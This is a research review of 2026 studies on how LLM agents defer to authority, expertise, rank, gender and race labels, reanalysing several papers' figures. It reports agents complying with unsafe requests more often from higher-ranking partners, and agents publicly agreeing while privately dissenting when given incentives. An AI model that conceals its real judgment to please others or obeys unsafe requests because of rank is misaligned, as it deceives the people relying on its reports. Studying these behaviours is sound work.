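*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of authority. Its categories come from *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), in which the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven count expertise as a form of power. The labels for legitimate power, or formal position, were "judge", "foreman" and "management". The labels for referent power, which rests on respect or a wish to be like someone, were "supervisor", "leader" and "mentor", and those for expert power were "specialist", "expert" and "attorney". Some assignments are debatable, since a supervisor also holds a formal position.

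An agent called "General Public" and an agent with one of the nine labels discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. They alternated for 12 turns, starting with General Public. Their instructions differed only in the role name. The researchers chose a task without a definitive answer so that the agents would not converge merely because one was demonstrably right.

At several points, each agent privately scored both texts out of ten. Choi and colleagues treated the authority's preference after its first message as fixed and counted how often General Public shared that preference at turn 1, before the authority had spoken, and at turns 4, 8 and 12. Agreement rose between turns 1 and 4 in 35 of the 36 combinations of label, model and dataset, and usually changed little after that.

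According to Choi and colleagues, expert and referent labels had more influence than legitimate ones in both GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Averaging their results for the three labels of each kind supports this only for GPT-4o:

| Rise in agreement from turn 1 to turn 4, in points | Legitimate | Referent | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval (80 pairs of texts) | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat (60 pairs) | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
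| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

DeepSeek R1's agents agreed so often from the start that their results may hide a difference. On Topical-Chat, agreement reached 100% for all three expert labels and could not rise further.

The General Public agent might have been persuaded by the authority's arguments rather than its title. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues therefore took finished conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second speaker's label. With GPT-4o on FairEval, the label changed how the second agent itself scored the texts. The two agents' first preferences matched in 91.3% of cases when both were General Public, but in 53.8% when the second was "judge" and 65.0% when it was "expert".

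Choi and colleagues infer that General Public comes to agree with agents that have authority because those agents hold to their positions and General Public is flexible, not because it actively defers to them. Holding firm is half of what expectation states theory predicts, but the evidence for it is mixed. The published percentages imply that the GPT-4o "judge" gave both texts the same score in 31 of the 80 cases. These ties account for most of its disagreements with General Public, and declining to choose is not holding firm. DeepSeek R1 rarely gave ties, and its first-round agreement dropped on FairEval, from 93.8% to between 80.0% and 87.5% depending on the label, but it did not drop consistently on Topical-Chat.

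It is harder to tell whether General Public yields more to an authority than to an equal. With DeepSeek R1 on FairEval, General Public initially disagreed with the "leader" in 15 cases and with an ordinary partner in five. By turn 4, no disagreements with the leader remained, and one with the ordinary partner did. General Public gave way almost every time in both conditions, and five cases are too few to reveal a difference.

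### Answers attributed to experts

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, removed the arguments. They gave four models yes-or-no questions and added a sentence saying, for instance, that nine domain experts had all answered "no". Other versions attributed the same answer to friends or to other language models. There were 300 questions each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. The reported answer was correct about half the time, so it carried no information on average, but the prompts gave no indication of this.

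| Share of cases in which models gave the wrong answer they had been shown | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. The models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong even with no added sentence, so nine language models added about 5 percentage points of error on those questions, and nine experts added about 25.

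For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the odds of each answer. On the reading questions, a wrong answer from nine experts typically multiplied the odds of that answer by almost 3,000. The same answer from other language models multiplied them by about 40, and from friends by about 10. The label thus affects the odds even where the final answer stays the same.

In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. When the person was an expert, models that changed their original answer moved towards the person in 91% of cases on reading comprehension, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral judgment. When the person was a friend, the figures were 40%, 38% and 28%. But such changes were rare. Even with an expert involved, the models kept their original answer on about 93% of the reading and reasoning questions.

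This experiment is the best evidence that models treat expertise as a sign of competence, because the experts cannot give the model orders and offer no arguments that could differ in quality. Bajaj and Tiganj note that the models may instead have learned to comply with any cue that suggests deference. The experiment also leaves out much of what happens in a group, since the models have no persona of their own and learn of the experts' answers from a user rather than from the experts.

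### Experts and seniors who do not prevail

In an actual discussion, agents may not defer to a member they know is the expert. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire. One agent had the coast guard's expert reasoning. The team's ranking error was 55.6% higher than the expert's own when the others did not know who the expert was, and 58.6% higher when they did. This happened even though the researchers had optimised the prompts to encourage deference. Human teams usually match their best member once they know who it is.

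The agents often proposed a compromise, and the experts often accepted one. A yes-or-no question allows no compromise, which may be why experts look more powerful in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments. On benchmarks with a single correct answer, Pappu and colleagues used teams of different models, and naming the expert did help in four out of five cases. For example, accuracy rose from 63% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and from 28% to 36% on a very hard general test.

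In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), a senior title did not reliably lead agents to hold out against their subordinates either. The paper tests senior agents whose role is to weigh, check or pass on their subordinates' reports. They rarely adopted a planted procedural error (2.9% of rulings), but in some conditions they followed a majority of generic reviews in up to 71% of decisions. Some agreement is to be expected, since considering those reviews is part of their job.

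### Competence or obedience

The role pairs in Vijjini and colleagues' study combine competence with authority, and the topics can make the two even harder to separate. One opening message in the science category is a request for more money for astronomical research. If a lab director makes the request, the technician may agree simply because the director is responsible for the budget.

Another of their experiments suggests that the same roles do elicit obedience. One agent made an unsafe or inappropriate request that the other should have refused. GPT-5 agents complied with 7.4% of requests from a higher-ranking partner and 5.2% of those from a lower-ranking one. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 11.5% and 8.1%, and all six models complied more often with the higher-ranking partner. Whether to refuse such a request does not depend on whose answer is more likely to be right, so presumed competence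 is a poor explanation for compliance. Obedience may therefore account for some of the persuasion gap as well.

One way to separate the two is to ask agents for their opinion in private. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had two agents with different roles discuss a decision, such as whether to promote someone or submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave one answer for its partner to see and another that was supposedly confidential. With the roles alone, the first agent's two answers differed in 2.8% of cases. When the prompt also gave that agent something to gain from agreeing, or something to lose from disagreeing, they differed in 39.9% of cases, ranging from about 9% to over 90% depending on the model (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respectively). One agent said confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with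 the committee" to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence for a promotion insufficient.

Agents can therefore give way without being convinced, at least in what they write. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress that a confidential answer is another output, not a direct view of what a model believes. But if a "teacher" agreed with a "principal" in public and took it back in private, the agreement would be hard to attribute to the principal's presumed competence. The persuasion experiments did not include a check for such private reversals.

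Among people, power can create an impression of competence. *Influence Over Observers of Structural Power* (Willer, Troyer and Lovaglia, 2005) builds on earlier findings that people expect more competence from someone who has held a strong bargaining position. Once the advantage was gone, however, that person had no extra influence over those on the losing side, perhaps because they resented how it had been used. Observers had less reason for resentment, and a partner who had held a high-power position influenced them more than one who had held a low-power position. If models have learned a similar association, removing the word "boss" from a prompt will not be enough to separate authority from competence. A better test would keep the rank and remove the authority, as Berger and colleagues did when they told sergeants that the captain came from a distant unit. For example, a teacher could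 talk to the principal of another school.

### Who writes the argument, and who reads it

High-ranking personas may also have more influence because they write differently. In the persuasion experiment, the opening messages did not depend on rank, but the agents wrote all later messages in character. The differences in pronouns show that rank can affect their style. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) show in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that style and length can matter even when agents have no titles. They had one agent make a final decision after reading five others' answers, one of which argued for a wrong option. The decision became less accurate as that argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Relabelling a finished conversation, as Choi and colleagues did, rules out this explanation, and so does reporting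 answers without arguments.

The persuasion gap also doesn't show which agent is responsible for it, because swapping the persuader changes both roles at once. Agents playing principals may be convincing, or agents playing teachers may tend to agree with everyone. Pairing each role with a partner that has no persona, as Li and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations.

### Which predictions the studies test

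These results provide little evidence about the first prediction, that a status advantage brings influence even when it is irrelevant to the task. A domain expert is supposed to know about the question, and a bishop may well know more than a priest about the philosophical topics they were given. Barkett's film-review experiment tests irrelevant status more directly.

The second prediction, that relevant characteristics count for more, has some support. Models followed experts more than friends, and GPT-4o responded more to expert labels than to formal positions. Batra and colleagues also found that a stated track record affected answers more than professional status did. But none of these comparisons changes relevance while holding prestige constant.

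The studies by Vijjini, Choi, Bajaj and their colleagues do not test the third and fourth predictions, because none measured influence between two high-ranked or two low-ranked agents, or combined several status cues in one agent. They test the fifth only in part, because they count which agents yield or hold firm but do not measure how competent the agents expect each other to be.

The sixth prediction limits what the persuasion results can show. One agent had a case to argue and the other had an objection to it, so they were not simply working together to find the best answer. Such an exchange falls outside the theory's scope conditions, so a gap between ranks neither contradicts nor confirms the theory. Choi and colleagues' task fits the conditions better, since both agents had to judge which text was better, but it also provides the least clear evidence that partners defer to a label.

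## The case that demographic advantage is reversed

Expectation states theory predicts that men and White people will have more influence wherever people associate them with greater competence, even on questions unrelated to gender or race. If language models have learned the same associations from human writing, agents called "man" or "White" should have more influence than agents called "woman" or "Black". Li and colleagues found the opposite in most of their tests.

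The researchers used two tasks. The first was answering 455 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, left after removing those that all three of their models (GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3) consistently got right or consistently got wrong. In the second, one agent tried to persuade another to change its stance on a claim. The 854 claims covered political, ethical and social issues, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras, but excluded any that were explicitly about gender or race.

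### The same words under different labels

To measure trustworthiness, Li and colleagues had an agent with a persona interact for one round with an agent without one. The first agent gave the same answer or argument under every persona label, so if the second agent adopted it more often from a "woman" than from a "man", only the label could explain the difference.

| How often the second agent adopted the first agent's position | No persona | Woman | Man | Black | White |
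|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science questions | 82.7% | 86.8% | 85.5% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, science questions | 40.8% | 52.9% | 43.6% | 54.5% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, science questions | 57.2% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 54.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, claims | 67.9% | 77.0% | 71.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro, claims | 38.3% | 44.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, claims | 75.4% | 80.4% | 76.7% | 82.1% | 72.5% |

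The study also included Hispanic and Asian personas, and "White" had the lowest figure of the four races in every row. The gap was especially large for GPT-4o on the claims, where "White" was 9.9 points below the next lowest persona.

The results for men are less uniform. Of the five gender personas (man, woman, trans man, trans woman and non-binary), "man" had the lowest figure on GPT-4o and Gemini. On DeepSeek, however, "man" had the highest figure on the science questions, and "non-binary" had the lowest on the claims. Some gaps are also tiny. GPT-4o's 1.3-point difference between women and men on the science questions amounts to about 12 of 910 cases.

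On the claims, "White" persuaders did 1.5 to 3.7 points worse than persuaders with no label, while "Black" persuaders did 7 to 10 points better. Most of the racial gap therefore comes from the Black persona's advantage. "Man" personas did slightly better than no label on all three models, so they were at a disadvantage only compared with other genders.

The reversal is clearest on the claims, which are a poor test of the theory. The scope conditions require the two agents to look for the best answer together, but Li and colleagues told the persuaders never to change their position. They also told the other agent to state its stance without giving reasons, because Gemini and DeepSeek otherwise hardly ever changed their minds in the first round. The science questions fit the theory much better. In these single-round tests, only Gemini showed a large reversal for both gender and race.

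### Holding on to an answer

If models ranked women above men and Black people above White people, agents with the persona "woman" or "Black" should persuade more and yield less. Li and colleagues tested whether they yield less by measuring insistence, with the persona agent responding to an unlabelled partner.

They conclude that advantaged groups are less insistent, but their detailed results are mixed. On the science questions, "White" agents kept their answers less often than "Black" agents on Gemini (41.7% against 47.5%) and DeepSeek (43.8% against 45.6%), but slightly more often on GPT-4o (14.7% against 13.8%). On the claims, "female" agents kept their answers slightly less often than "male" agents on GPT-4o (30.1% against 30.9%) and Gemini (60.4% against 63.0%).

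The male persona was the least insistent of the genders with Gemini on the science questions, at 47.1%. The published table gives a lower average for the non-binary persona, 45.6%, but this appears to be a misprint, since the two figures behind it average 52.0%. The male persona was also the least insistent with DeepSeek on the claims, but not in the other four combinations of model and task.

Gemini's results on the claims are especially hard to reconcile with a reversed status order. Of the racial personas, "White" was the least persuasive but also the most insistent, keeping its stance in 69.1% of cases. If the model expected White people to be less competent, an agent playing one should have been easier to persuade than the others.

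### Longer debates and larger groups

When both agents had personas and debated the science questions for five rounds, groups adopted the woman's first answer about 8% more often than the man's, averaged over the three models. When agents debated the claims, Black agents persuaded White agents more often than the reverse, by almost 10 points on GPT-4o and Gemini and by 24 points on DeepSeek. Agents also agreed more with partners who shared their persona. As in any debate longer than one round, differences in writing may have contributed to these gaps.

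To test the effect of race, Li and colleagues also ran the science debates with four and six agents, half of them Black and half White. All agents of one race started with the correct answer, and all agents of the other started with the same wrong answer. If race made no difference, the group should have settled on the correct answer equally often whichever race started with it. The table shows how much more often it did so when the Black agents started with the correct answer, counting only debates that reached a consensus.

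| Gain in accuracy when Black agents started with the correct answer, in points | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +9.0 | +11.6 | +9.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | +16.8 | −9.9 | −12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +15.0 | +11.7 | +6.2 |

On GPT-4o and DeepSeek, Black agents had more influence at every group size. On Gemini, they had more influence in pairs, but White agents had more in larger groups. Yet on the claims, Gemini's gap in favour of Black persuaders grew from 10 to 27 points as the number of persuaders increased. No fixed ranking of the two races can explain both Gemini results. About 40% of the debates between pairs on GPT-4o ended without a consensus, so the influence figure for those pairs leaves out many cases.

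### Elections by people and by models

The studies discussed so far compare models with a prediction about people, but *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) compares them with actual people in the same situation. The researchers recruited 748 people online and put them in groups of four, each with two men and two people who did not use the pronoun "he". Members discussed a sea-survival exercise by text and rated how willing they were to lead. The two most willing became candidates, and the group elected one of them by ranked voting. Everyone's pay depended partly on how well the leader then did on a similar task. Everyone also did this task alone, so the researchers knew who would have been the best choice.

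In 88 groups, members saw one another's names and pronouns. In the other 99, they saw only neutral aliases such as "Bear" or "Cat". Men and others did about equally well on the task, but the groups that saw names and pronouns elected men 57 times out of 88 (65%), compared with 54 times out of 99 (55%) in the groups with aliases.

Men were also more willing to lead. In the groups with visible identities, they rated their willingness at 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.5 for everyone else. This does not explain the result by itself. In the 76 of those groups where only one of the two candidates was a man, the man won 50 times. The theory predicts this if people treat gender as a sign of competence. The evidence that hiding identities removed the effect is weaker, because the fall from 65% to 55% is only about 1.4 standard errors.

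Qian and colleagues then recreated the groups with language models. Each agent received one participant's profile and the transcript of the human discussion, rated its willingness to lead, and voted. The agents did not deliberate together, so the experiment shows how models judge members of a group but not how models influence those members.

The "leader gap" in the table is how much worse the elected leader did on the task than the group's best member. For the models, it uses the agents' own scores.

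| Who voted | Men elected, identities visible | Men elected, aliases | Leader gap, visible | Leader gap, aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 55% | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 58% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 59% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57% | 73% | 2.0% | 4.2% |

Qian and colleagues call Gemini and GPT "mirrors" because, when identities were visible, these models chose the same leader as the human group more often than chance. Gemini did so in 46% of groups, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers call Claude a "mask" because it seemed to correct the human bias and choose better leaders.

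Neither description fits the whole table. With identities visible, GPT elected men exactly half the time, so it did not reproduce the human preference for men. Claude's small leader gap may be partly an artefact, because its agents scored almost the same on the task. In 82 of the 88 groups, at least one man and one other member tied for the best score, so the groups had little opportunity to elect a weaker leader.

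When the agents had aliases, Claude elected men more often than the human participants did. Its agents still knew their own gender, and those playing men were more willing to lead (6.0 against 4.6 out of 10). In 25 of the 99 groups, both candidates were men. When Qian and colleagues removed the profiles, Claude elected agents based on men only 52% of the time.

None of the three models elected women more often than men, so this experiment does not support a reversal. The experiment is limited, however, because each agent was instructed to behave like a particular participant, using a profile that included that participant's views on whether men or women make better leaders. An agent that voted for a man could have been following those views.

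### Moral debates and newer models

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) added social class and nationality. They combined six attributes into 500 personas and had pairs of agents debate 131 relationship dilemmas that had split human judges evenly. After each turn, the agents rated who was more to blame on a five-point scale. The researchers measured how often a debate reached agreement and how often an agent's final rating matched its first.

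Persuasiveness showed no clear trend across upper-, middle- and lower-class personas. The results for gender depended on the model. With GPT-4o, male personas were more confident and persuasive, which matches the pattern that Liu and colleagues draw from research on people, but Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B showed the opposite. Personas from Brazil and France were more persuasive, and those from India were less so. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the direct communication style of individualist Western societies, but this does not obviously explain the result for Brazil. Political ideology and personality had stronger effects than class, gender or nationality.

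In these debates, each agent's prompt included its partner's argument but not its partner's persona. An agent could learn that it was talking to an upper-class man only if the argument revealed it. The results therefore mostly reflect how each persona argues and how firmly it holds its view. They give little evidence about whether agents defer to a class or gender label.

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*. They ran about eight million conversations on eight open-weight models (which anyone can download), including the fairly recent Ministral 3 and GLM 4.7 Flash. In each conversation, an agent with a demographic label talked to one without a label. Whenever the two disagreed, the researchers recorded whether each adopted the other's answer in the next round. They counted an effect as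 robust only if it was statistically significant on all three of their question sets.

The researchers hid the label from the partner to see how it affects the agent that has it. In six combinations of model and demographic pair, agents labelled Black, female or older held their positions more firmly than those labelled White, male or young. No robust effect went the other way. Most of these six combinations involved Ministral 3 or Qwen3.

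When Tang and colleagues instead showed the label to the partner, they found only three robust effects among 48 combinations, all on GLM 4.7 Flash. The partner yielded more to a Black agent than to a White one, whether the labelled agent was playing a person or serving as that person's AI assistant. It also yielded more to a woman than to a man, but only when the agent was playing a person.

Li and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their clearest results concerned how partners react to a label, while in the newer models the label more often affected the labelled agent's own firmness. Requiring significance on all three sets of questions may have hidden weaker reactions by partners. Still, the partner's reaction is the effect that most resembles deference to status, and seven of the eight models show little sign of it.

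Tang and colleagues also found that superficial changes to a prompt can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. In tests without conversation, they varied only the layout of the answer options and whether the model answered before or after reasoning. For GLM 4.7 Flash, these changes reversed the measured bias in several categories, including disability and physical appearance. Li and colleagues describe only one wording of the persona prompt for each task, so another wording might have given different results.

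### Where a reversal could come from

One possible cause of the reversal is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to avoid harmful or prejudiced answers. The human writing that a model first learns from contains prejudice against women and minorities. Training against this prejudice could overcorrect and leave the model favouring these groups.

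Studies of hiring give some support to this idea. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using about 24,000 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points and, in a similar test, favoured men by 1.9 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names or men. Nine of these 13 significantly favoured Black names, and ten of the 12 tested for gender favoured women.

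Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on a decision that models leave out of their stated reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring decisions and found 11 such effects of gender and 11 of race, all favouring women or Black candidates by about 3 to 5 points. Overcorrection in post-training could produce this one-sided pattern.

Post-training could also explain why rank and demographics seem to work differently. Developers have good reason to train models not to favour men or White people, but less reason to train them not to favour principals over teachers. Post-training could therefore change how a model treats gender and race without removing the deference to rank that it learned from human text.

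However, the hiring studies compare different models, which vary in size and training data as well as in post-training. A better test would run the same debates on one model before and after post-training. Vijjini and colleagues did something close to this for rank. They compared models before and after preference training and found almost no change in the persuasion gap. The same comparison for gender and race would show whether preference training creates the reversal.

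Li and colleagues used model versions from between August 2024 and March 2025. If developers have since learned to avoid overcorrection, current models may no longer show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant preference by race or gender. Other recent models still favoured Black names, including GLM-5.1 by 1.6 points and Qwen3.5 by 1.0. Repeating the original label swaps on current models would show whether the effect on influence has faded too.

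Even within a model, the direction of the bias can depend on how the task is worded. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that most models scored non-White candidates higher than White ones when a job advertisement used inclusive language. When the advertisement stressed cultural fit, Mistral gave non-White candidates lower scores. If overcorrection causes the reversal, it may depend on cues that fairness is at issue.

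Another explanation is that models treat identity as relevant experience. A Black speaker may seem better placed to judge a claim about policing, even if the claim never mentions race. In one of the example debates, three persuaders argued against the claim that "punishment should fit the criminal". They needed three rounds to convince a Black agent when they were White agents, but only one to convince a White agent when they were Black agents starting from the same arguments. If this explanation is right, the reversal would not contradict expectation states theory, which predicts that people with relevant experience have more influence.

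The explanation fits the single-round results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, where the gap between Black and White personas was 10 to 11 points on the claims but less than 2 on the science questions. It fits Gemini less well, because Gemini showed a gap of 8 points on the science questions, and race gives no relevant experience of particle physics. Sorting the claims by how closely they relate to race or gender would test the explanation more directly. If it is right, the gap should shrink as the connection weakens.

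Li and colleagues point to growing public distrust of elites as a possible explanation. But most men and most White people are not part of an elite, and neither label mentions wealth or office. If models had learned to distrust elites, high-ranking personas should have had less influence, yet in Vijjini and colleagues' experiment they persuaded more often than lower-ranking ones on all six models. To explain why advantaged personas yielded more on the science questions, Li and colleagues cite a theory that people with more resources can trust others more easily because misplaced trust harms them less. A model has no resources to lose, so this could apply only if it had learned to imitate such people.

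### Can the theory accommodate a reversal?

A defender of expectation states theory could reply that a reversal is consistent with the theory, because populations differ in which state of a characteristic they value more. Perhaps post-training has given models a "culture" in which "woman" and "Black" are the more valued states.

This reply is legitimate, but it needs evidence of what models value other than who wins the debates. Without that evidence, a defender could say that the model values women more if women win and men more if men win, so no result could count against the theory.

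Researchers would need to take an independent measure before the debates. They could show a model the same answer under different labels and ask how competent its author is, both at the task and in general. They could then predict, for each model, which label will have more influence. If a model rated women as more competent but followed men, the reply would fail for that model. Direct questions may not be enough, because a model trained to avoid prejudice might rate men and women equally and still respond differently when a name merely implies a gender.

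The hiring studies offer a rough version of this measure, with mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.1 points. In the single-round tests on the slightly earlier DeepSeek-V3, women persuaded agents more easily on the claims, but agents adopted men's answers more often on the science questions. A preference for women in hiring would have predicted only the result on the claims. But a model might invite more women to interview to make up for discrimination, without expecting them to be better at the job.

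Some studies measure judgments of competence more directly. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models shown identical CVs rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. In the experiments with invented skills described earlier, higher pay alone gave people more influence. Women would therefore have higher status in these models if it were measured by rated qualifications, but men would if it were measured by recommended pay. Researchers would have to choose their measure before they know who wins the debates.

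## The case that models follow instructions about rank

An agent labelled "junior trainee" may defer because it is following instructions in its prompt, which is a simpler explanation than status. Developers train chat models to follow instructions. If this is the whole explanation, the agent's deference should disappear when the prompt no longer specifies who takes precedence. Barkett reached roughly this conclusion after adapting the Air Force experiment for language models.

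### Rating film reviews in pairs

Each trial had four phases. First, two agents read the same film review and separately rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Second, each agent read an introduction giving its partner's gender, education, experience, achievements, institution and expertise, and learned that the partner would see the same details about it. Third, each agent saw both ratings. Fourth, each agent was reminded that taking its partner's judgment into account was legitimate and valuable, and that accuracy mattered more than consistency, and then gave a final rating.

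The agents exchanged only numbers, so neither could win by arguing better or sounding more confident. This is an advantage over the persuasion experiments, where a high-ranking persona could also change how an agent wrote. Barkett used 500 reviews by ordinary film-goers and started new agents for each review.

In two of the six conditions, both agents ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. In the other four, one agent ran on GPT-4.1-nano and the other on the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which Barkett treats as less capable. The table shows how often each agent moved towards its partner's first rating. The gap is the second agent's rate minus the first's.

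| First agent and second agent | First deferred | Second deferred | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano as senior, nano as junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | +35.1 |
| Nano and nano, equal status | 42.5% | 44.1% | +1.6 |
| Nano as senior, GPT-3.5 as junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | +40.5 |
| Nano as junior, GPT-3.5 as senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |
| Nano and GPT-3.5, equal status | 75.7% | 77.9% | +2.2 |
| Nano and GPT-3.5, no status information | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |

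The labels produced a large gap in deference between identical models. Compared with the equal-status condition, the "senior expert" deferred 18 points less often and the "junior trainee" 15 points more often.

In the mixed pairs, only GPT-4.1-nano reacted strongly to status. High status cut its deference from 75.7% to 37.1%, while low status left it almost unchanged. GPT-3.5-turbo stayed near 75% whatever its label. When GPT-3.5-turbo was senior, the gap in deference changed sign but was only 3 points.

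### Credentials and orders

Barkett's interpretation rests largely on a pilot study. Its prompts described the agents' credentials and expertise, much as experiments with people do, and produced a gap of only 6 points (p = .23). Barkett then rewrote the prompts to give the agents ranks and state whose "judgment takes precedence". The 35-point gap appeared with these prompts.

On this account, a partner's doctorate and 18 years of experience are information, which the models mostly disregard. A statement that the partner's judgment should carry significant weight is an instruction about how to combine two ratings. Barkett suggests that models respond to the instruction because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer and so teaches models to follow instructions.

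Barkett also concludes that the models lack status generalization. When the weaker model was labeled the senior, the stronger one deferred no more than usual, and the weaker one still gave way. Barkett infers that the models have some implicit sense of their relative abilities, which a label cannot override. On this account, GPT-3.5-turbo defers because disagreement from a more capable model is a sign that its own answer is wrong.

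The models could also be reproducing published findings, as Barkett acknowledges. Their training data almost certainly included the 1972 article and a lot of later research on status. Barkett thinks simple reproduction is unlikely, partly because the models' results differ from those for people.

### Comparison with people

The comparisons and objections from here to the end of the discussion of the pilot are this report's analysis of Barkett's figures, except where they cite other work. They do not appear in the thesis.

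Subtracting a deference rate from 100% gives P(s), the probability of keeping an initial choice. Between identical models, P(s) is 75.9% for the senior and 40.8% for the junior. For the sergeants, it was 81% with a lower-ranking partner and 75% with a higher-ranking one. The models' gap is about six times the gap that rank alone produced among people.

This does not by itself suggest obedience. The sergeants' rank had no known bearing on the rectangles, whereas Barkett deliberately gave the agents credentials in sentiment analysis, the skill the task required. For two people who differ in the required ability, the 1977 formulas predict a gap of about 36 points if *q*, the strength of the effect of expectations, is 0.10. An agent that took "senior expert" as evidence of skill could produce a gap like the one Barkett found.

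The models' general firmness is easier to compare with people's. Averaged over the two agents, P(s) under equal status was 57% for identical models and 23% for the mixed pair. In the 28 experiments that Thye and Kalkhoff compiled, the corresponding value, *m*, ranged from 50% to 79%. The identical models' average was within this range, but the mixed pair yielded far more often than the people in any of those experiments.

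### Agents that already agree

However, the conversion is flawed because P(s) in the human experiment covers only trials in which the partner disagrees, while Barkett's deference rate covers all trials, including any in which the two agents began with the same rating. An agent cannot move towards a rating it already shares, so any such tie counts as holding firm. Two copies of one model probably tie more often than two different models, which would lower their maximum possible deference rate.

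Barkett's confidence intervals suggest that this matters a great deal. For identical models with equal status, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 3.0 points. With about 500 trials, it could be that narrow only if the two agents nearly always did the same thing, either both moving or both staying put. The same reasoning gives approximate figures for every condition:

| Estimated share of trials | Both moved | Only one moved | Neither moved |
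|---|---|---|---|
| Nano as senior, nano as junior | 24% | 36% | 40% |
| Nano and nano, equal status | 42% | 2% | 56% |
| Nano as senior, GPT-3.5 as junior | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| Nano as junior, GPT-3.5 as senior | 74% | 3% | 23% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5, equal status | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Nano and GPT-3.5, no status information | 74% | 3% | 23% |

In the mixed pairs, neither agent moved in 22% or 23% of trials, whatever the labels. The simplest explanation is that the agents had started with the same rating in those trials. If so, agents without a senior label moved almost every time they disagreed with their partner. Certain reviews may instead have made both agents hold firm despite a disagreement, but then the labels should have changed how often this happened. Counting the ties in the original ratings would show which explanation is right.

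If the ties explain these figures, three of the results look different, starting with the apparent effect of capability. Barkett compares GPT-3.5-turbo's deference in the mixed pair (77.9%) with GPT-4.1-nano's in the identical pair (44.1%) and attributes the difference to capability, but the reason may be that the mixed pair had more disagreements.

The second is the junior label's effect. The agents had their status descriptions before they gave their first ratings, so different descriptions may have led two copies of the same model to disagree more often. The extra disagreement could account for the whole rise in the junior's deference from 44.1% to 59.2%.

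Third, the senior label's effect becomes stronger. When trials in which neither agent moved are left out, the senior copy of GPT-4.1-nano kept its rating about 59% of the time when its partner was another copy, and about 52% when its partner was GPT-3.5-turbo. Other agents almost never kept theirs. The gap between senior and junior copies would then be about 59 percentage points instead of 35. Producing that gap with the 1977 formulas would require a *q* of about 0.16, which is high but within the range for people.

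On this reading, the status prompts mainly gave one model a reason to stand firm. Expectation states theory predicts that high-status members will stand firm, but a model told that its own assessments "carry the most weight" would also be expected to do so simply by following the instruction.

### Does capability override status?

Even without the problem of ties, the evidence that capability creates a hierarchy is weak. Under equal status, the two models deferred about equally, at 75.7% and 77.9%. If agents deferred to more capable partners, GPT-4.1-nano should have deferred less to GPT-3.5-turbo than to a copy of itself. Instead, its deference rose from 42.5% with the copy to 75.7% with GPT-3.5-turbo. That increase is about as large as the difference that Barkett attributes to the weaker model's lower capability.

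It is also unclear how either agent could have recognised a more capable partner. The published templates do not include the name of the partner's model, and each agent saw only one number from its partner. Barkett judges capability by the models' general specifications, such as how much text they can process, and does not report which model rated the reviews more accurately.

The status prompt may have had no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, whose deference varied by less than 4 points across four conditions, including the one that made it the senior. Pairing two GPT-3.5-turbo agents with different ranks would test this, but Barkett did not include such a pair. Without it, the failed reversal could mean either that capability overrides status or that an older model responds little to this kind of prompt. The low-status label also failed to make GPT-4.1-nano more deferential, but this is weak evidence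 too, because the model may already have been yielding in nearly every disagreement.

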